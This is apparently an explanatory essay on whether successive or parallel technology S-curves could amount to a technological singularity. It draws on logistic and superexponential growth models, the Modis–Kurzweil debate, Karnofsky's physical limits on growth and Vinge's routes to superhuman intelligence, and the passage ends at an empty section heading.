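# Whether several technology S-curves could add up to a singularity

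## S-curves, and what would count as a singularity

An S-curve is a growth path that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Railways, electric light and air travel all spread along curves of roughly this shape. A technological singularity is a hypothetical moment at which technical change becomes so fast that it breaks with everything before it. A single S-curve ends in a plateau, but a society has many technologies at once, and the plateau of one might not matter much if others are still climbing. The question is whether many S-curves, each with its own origin and limit, could together produce a singularity, or at least a change abrupt enough to be called one.

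Whether several S-curves could add up to a singularity depends largely on what "singularity" means. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and described the change as "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. Under the strict mathematical definition, however, an exponential curve has no singularity.

### The logistic curve

Suppose that a quantity A grows in proportion to its own size:

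dA/dt = kA

Here dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, and k, the growth rate, is that gain as a fraction of A. This makes A grow exponentially, doubling at equal intervals for ever.

Nothing physical does that, so the equation needs a brake: a term too small to notice while A is small, which later grows until it cancels the growth entirely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, subtracts kA²/K, which gives the standard equation for an S-curve, the logistic equation:

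dA/dt = kA − kA²/K = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. A/K is the share of the ceiling already reached, and the bracket is the share still left. Growth is almost exponential while A is much smaller than K, because the bracket is close to 1, and it stops when A equals K, because the bracket is then zero.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published this equation in 1838 as a model of population, having read Thomas Malthus on the subject, and a few years later gave the curve its name. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University rediscovered it in 1920. The equation has an exact solution, which *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* sets out for population density. With A₀ for the starting value, it is

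A(t) = K·A₀ / (A₀ + (K − A₀)e^(−kt))

Suppose 1% of households own a new device, the ceiling is 100%, and ownership would double every year without the brake, which makes k about 0.69. After three years the formula gives 7.5%, compared with 8% for pure exponential growth, a difference a survey could easily miss. Ownership reaches its midpoint of 50% after 6.6 years, when it is rising fastest, by about 17 percentage points a year. Pure exponential growth would have reached 99% by then. Ownership is 91% by year ten and passes 99% after a little over thirteen years, when it is rising by 0.7 points a year, the same rate as at the start.

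In this example, the number of households that get the device each year rises until the midpoint and then falls. The growth rate, which is the proportional gain, falls throughout, from about 69% a year at the start to 35% at the midpoint and 7% when nine in ten households have the device. So a single logistic curve never accelerates in the proportional sense, even while the yearly additions are rising. If the growth rate of technology as a whole has ever risen, one logistic curve cannot account for it.

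Not every S-curve is logistic, though. Ord points out that faster-than-exponential growth could slow in the same way, in which case the growth rate would rise for a while before the curve flattened.

### Spread and improvement

An S-curve can be an adoption curve, which tracks how many people use a technology, or a performance curve, which tracks how well the technology works. One can flatten while the other climbs. For example, telephones may keep getting better after nearly everybody owns one.

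Adoption and performance curves also have different kinds of ceiling. For adoption, K can't exceed the number of potential adopters, so anyone can put a rough upper bound on it in advance. For performance, K depends on physics and on the current design, and counting people can't bound it. Many of the classic logistic fits, such as those for canals, railways and airlines, describe adoption, while arguments about a singularity are mostly about performance. A good record of fitting adoption curves therefore supports claims about performance less than it seems to.

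Performance also has no natural scale. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength whose ratios give the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially.

Reliability is a starker example. Suppose that the share of tasks a machine gets right, A/K, follows a logistic curve towards 100%. At 99% it fails once in a hundred tasks, and at 99.9% once in a thousand. The average number of tasks per failure is 1/(1 − A/K), and substituting the logistic solution shows that this number grows exponentially with no ceiling, even as the share of correct tasks levels off. Anyone who claims that a technology has saturated should therefore say by which measure.

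### Growth that outruns the exponential

Exponential growth has a constant proportional growth rate. In doubly exponential growth, that rate grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises in proportion to size; the simplest case is dA/dt = kA². The last two are superexponential, meaning that their proportional growth rate keeps rising.

The table starts all of them at 1, growing at about 10% a year, beside a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100.

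| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.65 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |
| 30 | 17 | 20 | 194 million | no value |
| 60 | 80 | 403 | about 6 × 10¹⁷⁴ | no value |

The hyperbolic column doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, so that infinitely many doublings fit in before year ten. On a graph the curve closes in on a vertical line, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. Ord's name for any growth of this sort is singular growth. The doubly exponential column reaches preposterous numbers, but it has a finite value for every date, however late. (Singular growth is the harder of the two to get: on Ord's analysis a self-improving process can achieve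 it only if each round of improvement takes less and less time, down towards zero.)

The table also shows that some of the curves are hard to tell apart in the early years. At year five the logistic and exponential columns differ by less than 1%, and the doubly exponential and hyperbolic columns by less than 5%. The noise in real data is usually larger than that.

The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbola to data used world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates covering nearly two thousand years. Their formula is very close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the implied doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end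 of 2025. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was von Foerster's birthday and was chosen as a joke. The predicted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The fit itself was serious. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. They then became inaccurate because people chose to have fewer children. On the day the formula had predicted an infinite population, a little over eight billion people were alive and many governments were worried about low birth rates.

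Probably no one could have known from the data alone that the asymptote was spurious. *Footprints to singularity*, a later population model, uses a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially, and it comes within 10% of every population figure from 1700 to 1987. A hyperbola also fits the record. The paper's objection to the hyperbola is that it has no physical rationale and implies an unrealistic asymptote. So centuries of figures were not enough to determine which growth law was at work, even though only the hyperbola has a singularity.

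### Three meanings of "singularity"

*models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) lists several meanings of "singularity", including accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the arrival of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Some of these are causes and others are effects. The effects matter more for judging whether S-curves could add up to a singularity, and each amounts to an asymptote, a break or a failure of prediction.

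Ord uses "singularity" to mean an asymptote, where a quantity in a model goes to infinity at a finite date. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in the world. The usual belief is that the model will stop matching reality before that date, but may still be the best description of a long stretch of the growth. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the singularity, did not expect an asymptote either. Ord notes that Kurzweil favoured doubly exponential growth and found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

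A break, which could fairly be called a "singularity-like event", is a change so large and fast that the earlier trend no longer describes what happens. The shift from farming to industry was a break, even though nothing became infinite. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and has doubled about every fifteen years since industry took over.

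The failure of prediction is the oldest of the three senses. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technical progress, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is worse behaved than a vertical asymptote, because a function takes almost every possible value arbitrarily close to it. It is unclear from the anecdote whether von Neumann had this technical meaning in mind.

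In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge narrowed the idea in Ulam's sentence. He defined the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded", and he argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause it. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only more technical riches than people could ever properly absorb.

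These senses can conflict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an AI research group, described one school of thought whose strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and is therefore predictable. If that school is right about the curves, technology could change fast and still be predictable.

A process with a ceiling cannot have a true vertical asymptote, because it never gets above K. The only exception comes from the choice of measure. If a machine became perfectly reliable on some date, the average time between its failures would go to infinity on that date, even though nothing strange had happened. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the units.

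A bounded process can produce a break if its ceiling is high and its climb is short by the standards of the time. A logistic curve takes about 4.4/k years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. For the household device that is a little over six years, which looks gradual on a chart of one decade but almost vertical on a chart of a thousand years. How much the rise matters depends on how far the ceiling, K, is above the starting level. There is no agreed threshold for a singularity in this sense, and choosing a long enough time span can usually make a rise look like a break.

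Prediction can fail even in a bounded world, because a model breaks when its assumptions stop holding. Failed prediction alone is therefore a rather weak test for a singularity. Von Foerster's model failed in the 1990s because growth slowed, and nobody would call that a singularity. Vinge's version is stricter because the failure must come from greater-than-human minds, so it depends on the claim that technology can produce them.

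### Curves in sequence and curves in parallel

The question about S-curves has two forms, which call for different evidence.

In one form, the curves follow one another. As one technology nears its ceiling, a successor takes over, and the series traces a smooth overall trend, the envelope, that can keep rising after each curve has flattened. The idea is about a century old. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* recounts that Pearl and Reed suggested a human population might pass through a chain of logistic curves, each giving way to one with a new ceiling before its own plateau could show. They described the population of the United States this way up to 1930. Over the following decades, the country grew significantly more than their account allowed, and the explanation offered is that the United States, unlike the world, receives immigrants. Because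 one could always add another curve to account for them, a chain of S-curves is easy to fit to past data but much less useful for prediction.

Vinge applied the same picture to computers in the slides for the *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, which describe hardware improvement as "lying atop the curves of individual technologies". In the 1993 essay, Vinge had also imagined how such a chain might end. Designs would grow too complex for people to automate the work on them, and the performance curves would level off, leaving very powerful machines that no one could improve further. Vinge wrote that this would probably look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

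In the other form, the curves run side by side. Several technologies advance during the same years (Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence), and their combined effect might be abrupt even if no single one's is. Whether that happens depends largely on whether the curves are independent, so that the timing, speed and ceiling of each don't depend on the others, or coupled, so that progress on one changes the speed or ceiling of another. Independent curves would reach their steep stretches together only by luck or through a common cause. If the curves are coupled, a rise in one could trigger the rise in the next, or lift a ceiling that would otherwise have held.

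## The view that all growth levels off

On one view, the total of several S-curves must level off whether the curves are independent or coupled, because each of them does. Theodore Modis (2006) argued this in *The Singularity Myth*, against Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which extends exponential trends to the middle of this century. Modis is a physicist who forecasts markets and technologies by fitting logistic curves to them. "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential," he wrote, and whatever looks like one is the early part of a logistic curve. In his opinion, Kurzweil makes the same mistake as people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper, but on logarithmic paper.

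A believer in saturation can accept every exponential graph in Kurzweil's book. Early on, a logistic curve and an exponential are nearly the same, so a long exponential record is no evidence against a ceiling. (It is no evidence about the height of the ceiling either, which causes trouble later.)

### What runs out

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) applies the logistic equation to rabbits, rumours and products. In this equation, growth depends on both the size already reached and the room left to grow, so it is slow when either is small. A rumour, for example, spreads when people who have heard it tell people who haven't. It spreads slowly at first because few people can pass it on, and it slows down later because most people have already heard it.

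Sales of a product level off when it runs out of new customers. A rabbit population in a fenced field is limited by grass, and an industry may be limited by a raw material. A technology's performance levels off when the easy improvements run out. In *Moore's Curse*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, the Czech-born Canadian environmental scientist Vaclav Smil gives the example of steel. The energy needed to make a tonne fell from about 50 gigajoules in 1950 to less than 20 in 2010, or about 1.7% a year. This fall can't go on forever, because turning ore into metal takes some energy however good the furnace is. Smil finds that the basic technologies of energy, materials and transport mostly improve by 1.5 to 3% a year, far more slowly than microchips.

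Microchips are running out of room to shrink. Smil (2023) points out in *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down* that a silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, so a 2-nanometre connection is only ten atoms wide. The performance of the best processors grew by 52% a year between 1986 and 2003, by 23% a year between 2003 and 2011, and by less than 4% a year between 2015 and 2018.

Growth can also level off because people stop wanting more. Modis notes that nobody now asks for a thinner pocket calculator, and expects demand for computing power to stop growing in the same way, far below the levels Kurzweil forecasts.

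### Rivals as a brake

A technology can stall even when nothing has run out, because a rival has taken the room. Suppose that two technologies, A and B, serve the same market of size K. The logistic equation for A becomes

dA/dt = kA(1 − (A + B)/K)

The term in brackets now falls when either A or B grows. If B holds 60% of the market, A stops growing at 40%, even though K has not changed. If customers replacing worn-out equipment tend to choose B, A shrinks.

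Modis illustrates this with the world's sources of energy. Coal replaced wood as the main source in about 1870, and oil replaced coal in the middle of the twentieth century. Because the shares must add up to 100%, one fuel can gain share only if another loses it. The curves fit the past well but were less accurate as forecasts. The 1988 curves showed natural gas gradually replacing oil, but twenty years later coal had kept a much larger share than projected, at the expense of gas.

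A bigger problem with using this example against a singularity is that shares don't show whether the total is growing. In Scientific American's *The Paradox of Growth*, Smil says world energy use has risen nearly sevenfold since 1950. A fuel whose share halved would still supply about three and a half times as much energy as it did then. Competition strongly limits each technology, but the competitor that holds one technology back may well keep the total growing.

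### From one curve to the total

If the number of curves is fixed, the total must level off, since it can't exceed the sum of the separate ceilings. When new curves keep starting in a chain, Modis needs the further claim that the chain's envelope is itself an S-curve.

Modis gives two examples of smaller S-curves adding up to a larger one that flattens. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. But the number of stable elements and the size of Italy limited this growth regardless of which curves fit the data, so neither example shows that a chain of S-curves without an obvious limit would also have to flatten.

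A chain of S-curves might still be too slow to produce anything abrupt. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) says that periods of slow growth separate one curve from the next, and the 2012 chapter adds that these lulls last about as long as the bursts. Modis therefore expected the internet's decade of rapid growth to be followed by a decade of slow growth. He thought use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, and that use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a temporary ceiling of 33%. The expected lull did not happen. Well over half of the world's people are now online, which is possible only if use in the rest of the world went far past 33%. The forecast failed even though a ceiling should be easiest to find for an adoption curve like this one.

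Smil's book *Growth* (2019) makes the broader case, with curves for everything from bacteria to empires. Diane Coyle, in *Growth and civilisation*, interprets its common thread as the idea that physics sets limits, so almost everything follows a logistic curve. Smil applies this to the economy too, but he is much more cautious than Modis about saying when a particular curve will flatten. *Must Growth Doom the Planet?*, in The New Atlantis, concludes from the book that nobody can tell which kind of curve they are on until it is over.

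### Two per cent for 8,200 years

The most persuasive argument for a ceiling on the whole economy needs no curve-fitting at all. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. It then doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it has multiplied by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

For comparison, a high estimate of our galaxy's mass is 4.5 × 10^12 times the mass of the sun, or about 9 × 10^42 kilograms. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest element, it would contain about 5 × 10^69 atoms, which Karnofsky rounds up to 10^70. Every atom in the galaxy would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. People couldn't get more atoms from elsewhere, because leaving the galaxy within 8,200 years would require travelling far faster than light.

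Energy gives a tighter limit. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold each century, and matches the sun's entire output within 1,400 years. The galaxy has about a hundred billion (10¹¹) stars, so at the same growth rate, energy use would match their combined output after another 1,100 years.

The usual objection is that people could go on getting richer by making better things from the same amount of material, as a better song needs no more material than a worse one. Smil accepts this only in part. By his figures in Scientific American, world output has risen more than twelvefold since 1950, while energy use has risen less than sevenfold. But he says it "contradicts physical laws" for output to keep growing while the world uses steadily less energy and material. His reason is that about two billion people will be born by 2050 and will have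 basic needs. That is a good reason to expect demand to rise over the next few decades, but it isn't a law of physics.

Karnofsky gives a better answer in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, because he grants the objection and works out what it implies. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy each lived a full year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would pass that total in a little over 9,000 years, and 1,200 years later each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky doesn't call this a proof, and allows that such growth is possible in theory. But a trend only a couple of centuries old seems a weak reason to expect it.

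### Having a ceiling and being near it

These arguments rule out infinite growth, but not a very large and very fast rise before growth levels off, which is all that a singularity-like event requires. Karnofsky concludes only that the present rate of growth is temporary. It could give way to stagnation or collapse, but also to explosive growth, with the economy doubling every year or every month until it came near the limit.

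A ceiling determines how many doublings are left, and the growth rate determines how long they take. The table does not include the slowdown in growth near the ceiling.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level | Doublings left | Time at 2% a year | Time if doubling yearly | Time if doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 116 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 1,400 years | 40 years | 3.3 years |
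| 10^70 | 233 | 8,100 years | 233 years | 19 years |

The case against a singularity therefore depends on the ceilings being close, and Modis tries to show that they are. Kurzweil had written of the "knee" of an exponential, where it starts to look explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no real knee, because the place where it seems to bend depends on the vertical scale. But if "knee" means the moment when a trend begins to affect society seriously, Modis thinks one can estimate how much growth remains.

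When a logistic curve has covered a fraction p of the way to its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a proportion p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which is hard to overlook. So a trend that still looks exponential has probably covered less than 13% of the way, and its ceiling is at least seven times the present level. Modis argues that nothing below about a tenth of its final size can matter much to society, just as a seedling at that stage can easily be eaten by rabbits. If so, a trend that already matters has a ceiling no more than about ten times its present level, or fourteen times in his most generous example.

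The equation gives the minimum and the seedling gives the maximum, but only the maximum would exclude a singularity. A technology can matter a great deal at a thousandth of its ceiling. For example, computers were already changing offices worldwide in 1993, when Intel's Pentium processor had 3.1 million transistors. By 2018, according to Smil's figures, a processor could have 23.6 billion, about 7,600 times as many.

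Fitting a curve to the data doesn't reliably show where growth will level off either. Modis gets a ceiling of about 9 billion for world population from the figures since 1900, and 1.75 trillion from the figures since the time of Christ. He also fits a logistic curve closely to all the oil the United States has ever produced. But hydraulic fracturing unexpectedly gave production a second rise, so the first ceiling applied only to the old way of drilling. Pierre Desrochers recounts in *The Paradoxical Malthusian* (2020) that Smil uses American oil as a warning against such forecasts for this reason.

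In a reply printed with the 2012 chapter by Modis, Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computation, but puts the limit "trillions fold" above the level at the time. He objects to the internet example because the number of people doing anything is bound to saturate, and he argues that a basic measure of communications power would count bits, or bits per dollar, instead of users.

Even a tenfold ceiling is less reassuring than Modis thinks. World output has grown a little more than twelvefold since 1950, and a similar rise within ten years would be a break with past growth by almost any standard. Such a rise is consistent with the logistic equation, since k can take any value. Modis remarks that a logistic curve describes an explosion better than an exponential does, if it rises sharply enough.

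Vinge, replying to Modis in the same volume, asks how much computing power and what software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. If a singularity is defined as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, a ceiling on growth prevents it only if the ceiling is below the level required. Modis argues that thinking faster would not be enough, because machines would need bodies to study ours and could not build those bodies without already having the knowledge the study was meant to provide. That argument is about intelligence and does not depend on whether growth levels off.

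## The view that new curves replace old ones

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, agrees with Modis that each technical approach follows an S-curve. But he argues that progress can continue after the curve flattens, because people can switch to a different approach with its own S-curve.

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that progress along such a chain of curves keeps speeding up. It rests on two feedback loops. People use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, as engineers use computers to design better computers. People also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years, which meant the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

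In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) described how one curve gives way to the next. Engineers made vacuum tubes smaller every year until they could shrink them no further. Computer makers then moved to transistors, a different kind of device. Kurzweil attributes such changes to "research pressure". Presumably the pressure comes from companies that need faster machines to sell and can no longer get them from the old technology.

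### Five ways to build a computer

Kurzweil's main example is computing, where he treats Moore's law as the latest of five curves. Moore's law is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

| Technology | How it works | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical machines | Electric current moves mechanical counters | Calculators for the US census of 1890 |
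| Relays | Electromagnets open and close metal switches | A British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | Electrons crossing a vacuum do the switching | The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS in 1952 |
| Transistors | A small piece of semiconductor does the switching | Computers for the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | One chip holds many transistors | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

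To compare such different machines, Kurzweil worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after allowing for inflation. He plotted 49 well-known machines from the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upwards, which no single logistic curve could do. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

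Kurzweil also forecast that engineers would run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 at the latest, and that three-dimensional circuits would then take over. His model was the human brain, where connections are about ten million times slower than electronic circuits, but a vast number of them, arranged in three dimensions, work at once. He favoured circuits made of carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms.

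### Envelope curves

Forecasters were joining S-curves together long before Kurzweil. In the 1960s they plotted successive technologies on one chart, drew an envelope curve that touched each S-curve in turn, and extended it into the future. Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist whose book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* came out in 1969, defended the method.

The method appeals to forecasters because they don't need to know what the next technology will be. Someone who extended the envelope for computing in 1945 could have predicted machines far faster than any built from tubes, without knowing what a transistor was. But because the method uses no information about the next technology, forecasters also can't use it to tell when there won't be one.

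Ayres (2006), in *Turning point*, gives the reasoning behind this view: an economy has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than not. He still thought this was the strongest argument for expecting growth, but he no longer trusted it as far as 2100. Much of his evidence concerned how efficiently the United States turns fuel into useful work. That efficiency rose enormously over the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth. The largest gains in power stations and engines came before 1970, and progress then slowed. Ayres blamed the slowdown on two things: the easiest options had been exhausted, and regulation protected established electricity monopolies.

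Ayres concluded from the slowdown in efficiency and the country's growing debts that American economic growth could soon stop, but it didn't. The slowdown is still a useful counterexample, because efficiency had improved through several generations of engines and power stations before progress slowed, and no later technology sped it up again.

### Why the growth rate might rise

A chain of S-curves could produce an envelope that is merely exponential. Kurzweil expects more than that, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the mathematics. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

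V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds money. Suppose that spending on computation also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power. Then

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) · W

The growth rate is everything in front of W, and it now rises exponentially. This makes the growth of W doubly exponential.

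The weak point is spending on computation, which Kurzweil put at about a trillion dollars a year, roughly a fiftieth of world output in 2005. That share could double fewer than six times before it took up everything the world produced. After that, the growth rate of W could rise only as fast as the economy grew.

Kurzweil's other derivation needs no outside money. It starts from the value of a network such as the internet. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, had proposed that the value is proportional to the square of the number of users, n. Kurzweil thought this too high, because a doubling of the internet would make it more valuable to him but not twice as valuable. He took the value to each user to be proportional to log n, which makes the total proportional to n log n. Applied to knowledge or capability, A, the same rule gives

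dA/dt = kA log A

The idea seems to be that each piece of knowledge becomes more useful when there are more others to combine it with, but only slightly. The growth rate is k log A, so it rises as A rises. Log A itself grows exponentially, and A therefore grows doubly exponentially. However long A takes to get from 10 to 100, it takes the same time again to reach 10,000, and the same again to reach 100 million. It never becomes infinite. (Kurzweil's own version is dW/dt = W + W ln W. The extra W disappears if one measures knowledge in a different unit.)

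Ord arrived at the same equation before learning that Kurzweil had used it. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers working to improve AI, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A, so A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. Changing this to A^1.01 log A produces a singularity at a finite date, while with A^0.99 log A the growth rate eventually falls towards zero. Ord points out that growth could easily drop out of the narrow range between these outcomes if ideas became harder to find or researchers duplicated one another's work.

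The equation also has no term for any individual S-curve. It describes the envelope by assuming that new curves keep replacing old ones, so it isn't evidence that they will.

Kurzweil's more recent figures do not show the growth rate rising. In 2001 he fitted a doubly exponential formula to the twentieth-century data. If the formula is extended forward, computing power per dollar doubles every eleven months by 2023 and rises about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the actual rise at about 11,200-fold. That is a doubling every sixteen months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. His chart for 1939 to 2023 is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates exponential rather than doubly exponential growth. Such a large rise still supports his claim that computing can keep improving as individual technologies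 flatten.

### A singularity without infinity

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil also considered equations that reach infinity at a finite date, including the hyperbolic one. He doubted that a finite world could hold infinite knowledge, and he thought the trends so far were doubly exponential.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean "a rupture in the fabric of human history", when technology changes too fast for unaided human minds to follow. He said explicitly in 2001 that growth rates would stay finite, with no mathematical discontinuity. In 2024 he described the word as a metaphor, borrowed from physics because it conveys how hard the change is to comprehend with our present intelligence. He expects the singularity in about 2045, when he predicts people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. He also expects people to adapt, because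 their minds will improve as the change happens.

So Kurzweil's singularity is a break, but a doubly exponential curve has no point at which its character changes, so the curve alone can't date the break. Kurzweil got his dates by comparing computers with brains. In 2001 he estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023 and the computing power of ten billion brains in about 2049. He accepted that the hardware would also need the right software, which his growth equation does not cover.

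### What the chain needs

New curves can keep replacing old ones only if, each time, a successor with a higher ceiling arrives before the old technology stalls.

Research pressure gives people a reason to look for a successor, but it can't guarantee that one exists. The history of computing is weaker support for the replacement view than it seems. Kurzweil dates transistors to around 1947, when tube computers were still new, five years before the CBS election broadcast. The tubes' eventual stall can't have caused the invention of the transistor, though it may explain why computer makers switched. Kurzweil's more general reason for optimism is that each stage provides better tools for finding the next, while human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. This makes a successor more likely if physics allows one.

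The transistor's early invention did help with timing. A new technology usually begins on the slow part of its curve and performs worse than the one it will replace. If it starts at a hundredth of the old technology's performance and doubles every year, it needs nearly seven years to catch up, even if the old technology has stopped improving. A successor that starts late therefore leaves a lull in progress. Kurzweil points out such ripples in his charts of other information technologies, where growth speeds up with a new approach, levels off, and speeds up again with the next. Modis expected lulls as long as the bursts, but even those would delay a singularity-like event without ruling it out.

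A new technology can replace an old one without having a higher performance ceiling. Electric cars are replacing petrol cars for reasons that have little to do with top speed, so the change adds almost nothing to an envelope for travel speed. For the envelope to grow exponentially at a steady rate, each successor must raise the ceiling by the same factor at equal intervals. For the growth rate to rise, as Kurzweil expects, the factors must grow or the intervals must shrink.

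Kurzweil does not think new curves can keep replacing old ones forever. In 2001 he expected the limits of matter and energy to become a problem within a couple of centuries. His dispute with Modis is about how high the envelope of these curves will be by then.

### Successors picked in hindsight

A record of successful replacements may be weak evidence of how often replacement succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. One can always trace today's best technology back through its ancestors, and the path will look continuous because the dead ends are not on it. People are also unlikely to chart a series of curves for a technology that never had a second one.

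Kurzweil has answered a version of this objection about another of his charts, which shows the major events of biological and technological history coming at ever shorter intervals. Critics said he had included only events that fell on a straight line. He responded by plotting 14 lists that other people had compiled, including those of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagreed on details such as when language began, but the trend remained.

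This addresses the suspicion that Kurzweil chose the events to suit himself, but not a bias that all the compilers could share, since they all live at the recent end of their lists and know recent events in more detail.

The computing example is stronger, because the trend in calculations per dollar is the same whether one divides the machines into five technologies or eight. But hindsight may have influenced the choice of computing, which has improved far faster than the energy, materials and transport technologies that Smil studied. Ayres complained that Kurzweil and other optimists about growth concentrated on information technology, health and basic science, and left out food, housing and transport. Kurzweil applied his law to all technology in 2001, but when he restated it in 2024, he wrote of "information technologies like computing". The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it gives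 less reason to expect new curves to replace old ones in other fields.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains a forecast, which guards against hindsight better than any list. He predicted that computing power per dollar would keep rising after 2019, and it did, although by Smil's figures the best processors had almost stopped getting faster. Nanotubes played no part in the rise. The best machines on recent versions of the chart use Nvidia's graphics processors, which are integrated circuits that carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. Kurzweil's comparison with the brain suggested this parallelism, but apart from stacked memory the chips are still mostly flat. One could count them as a sixth technology or as a continuation of the fifth.

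## The view that separate technologies converge

Kurzweil's argument requires a new technology to take over each time an old one levels off. A different argument for a singularity starts from several technologies with separate origins that are advancing at the same time. If one stalls, another may still lead to superhuman intelligence, or several may combine into something that none could produce alone. Writers call both ideas "convergence", but a fact that supports one can undermine the other.

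### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge's 1993 essay lists four ways in which technology might create greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- People might become so closely connected to computers that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent.
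- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge called the number of routes "another reason for having confidence" that one of them would succeed. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with comments from 2003, when he still thought this range was reasonable.

Vinge classed networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, which means making people more intelligent instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was probably much easier than AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. It had also begun, and he thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. His suggestions for going further ranged from letting teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments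 to wiring computers into the optic nerve, which he thought could carry about a million bits per second. He considered the internet the fastest-moving project of this kind, and wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". AI has since advanced much further than the other three.

### From nanotechnology to robotaxis

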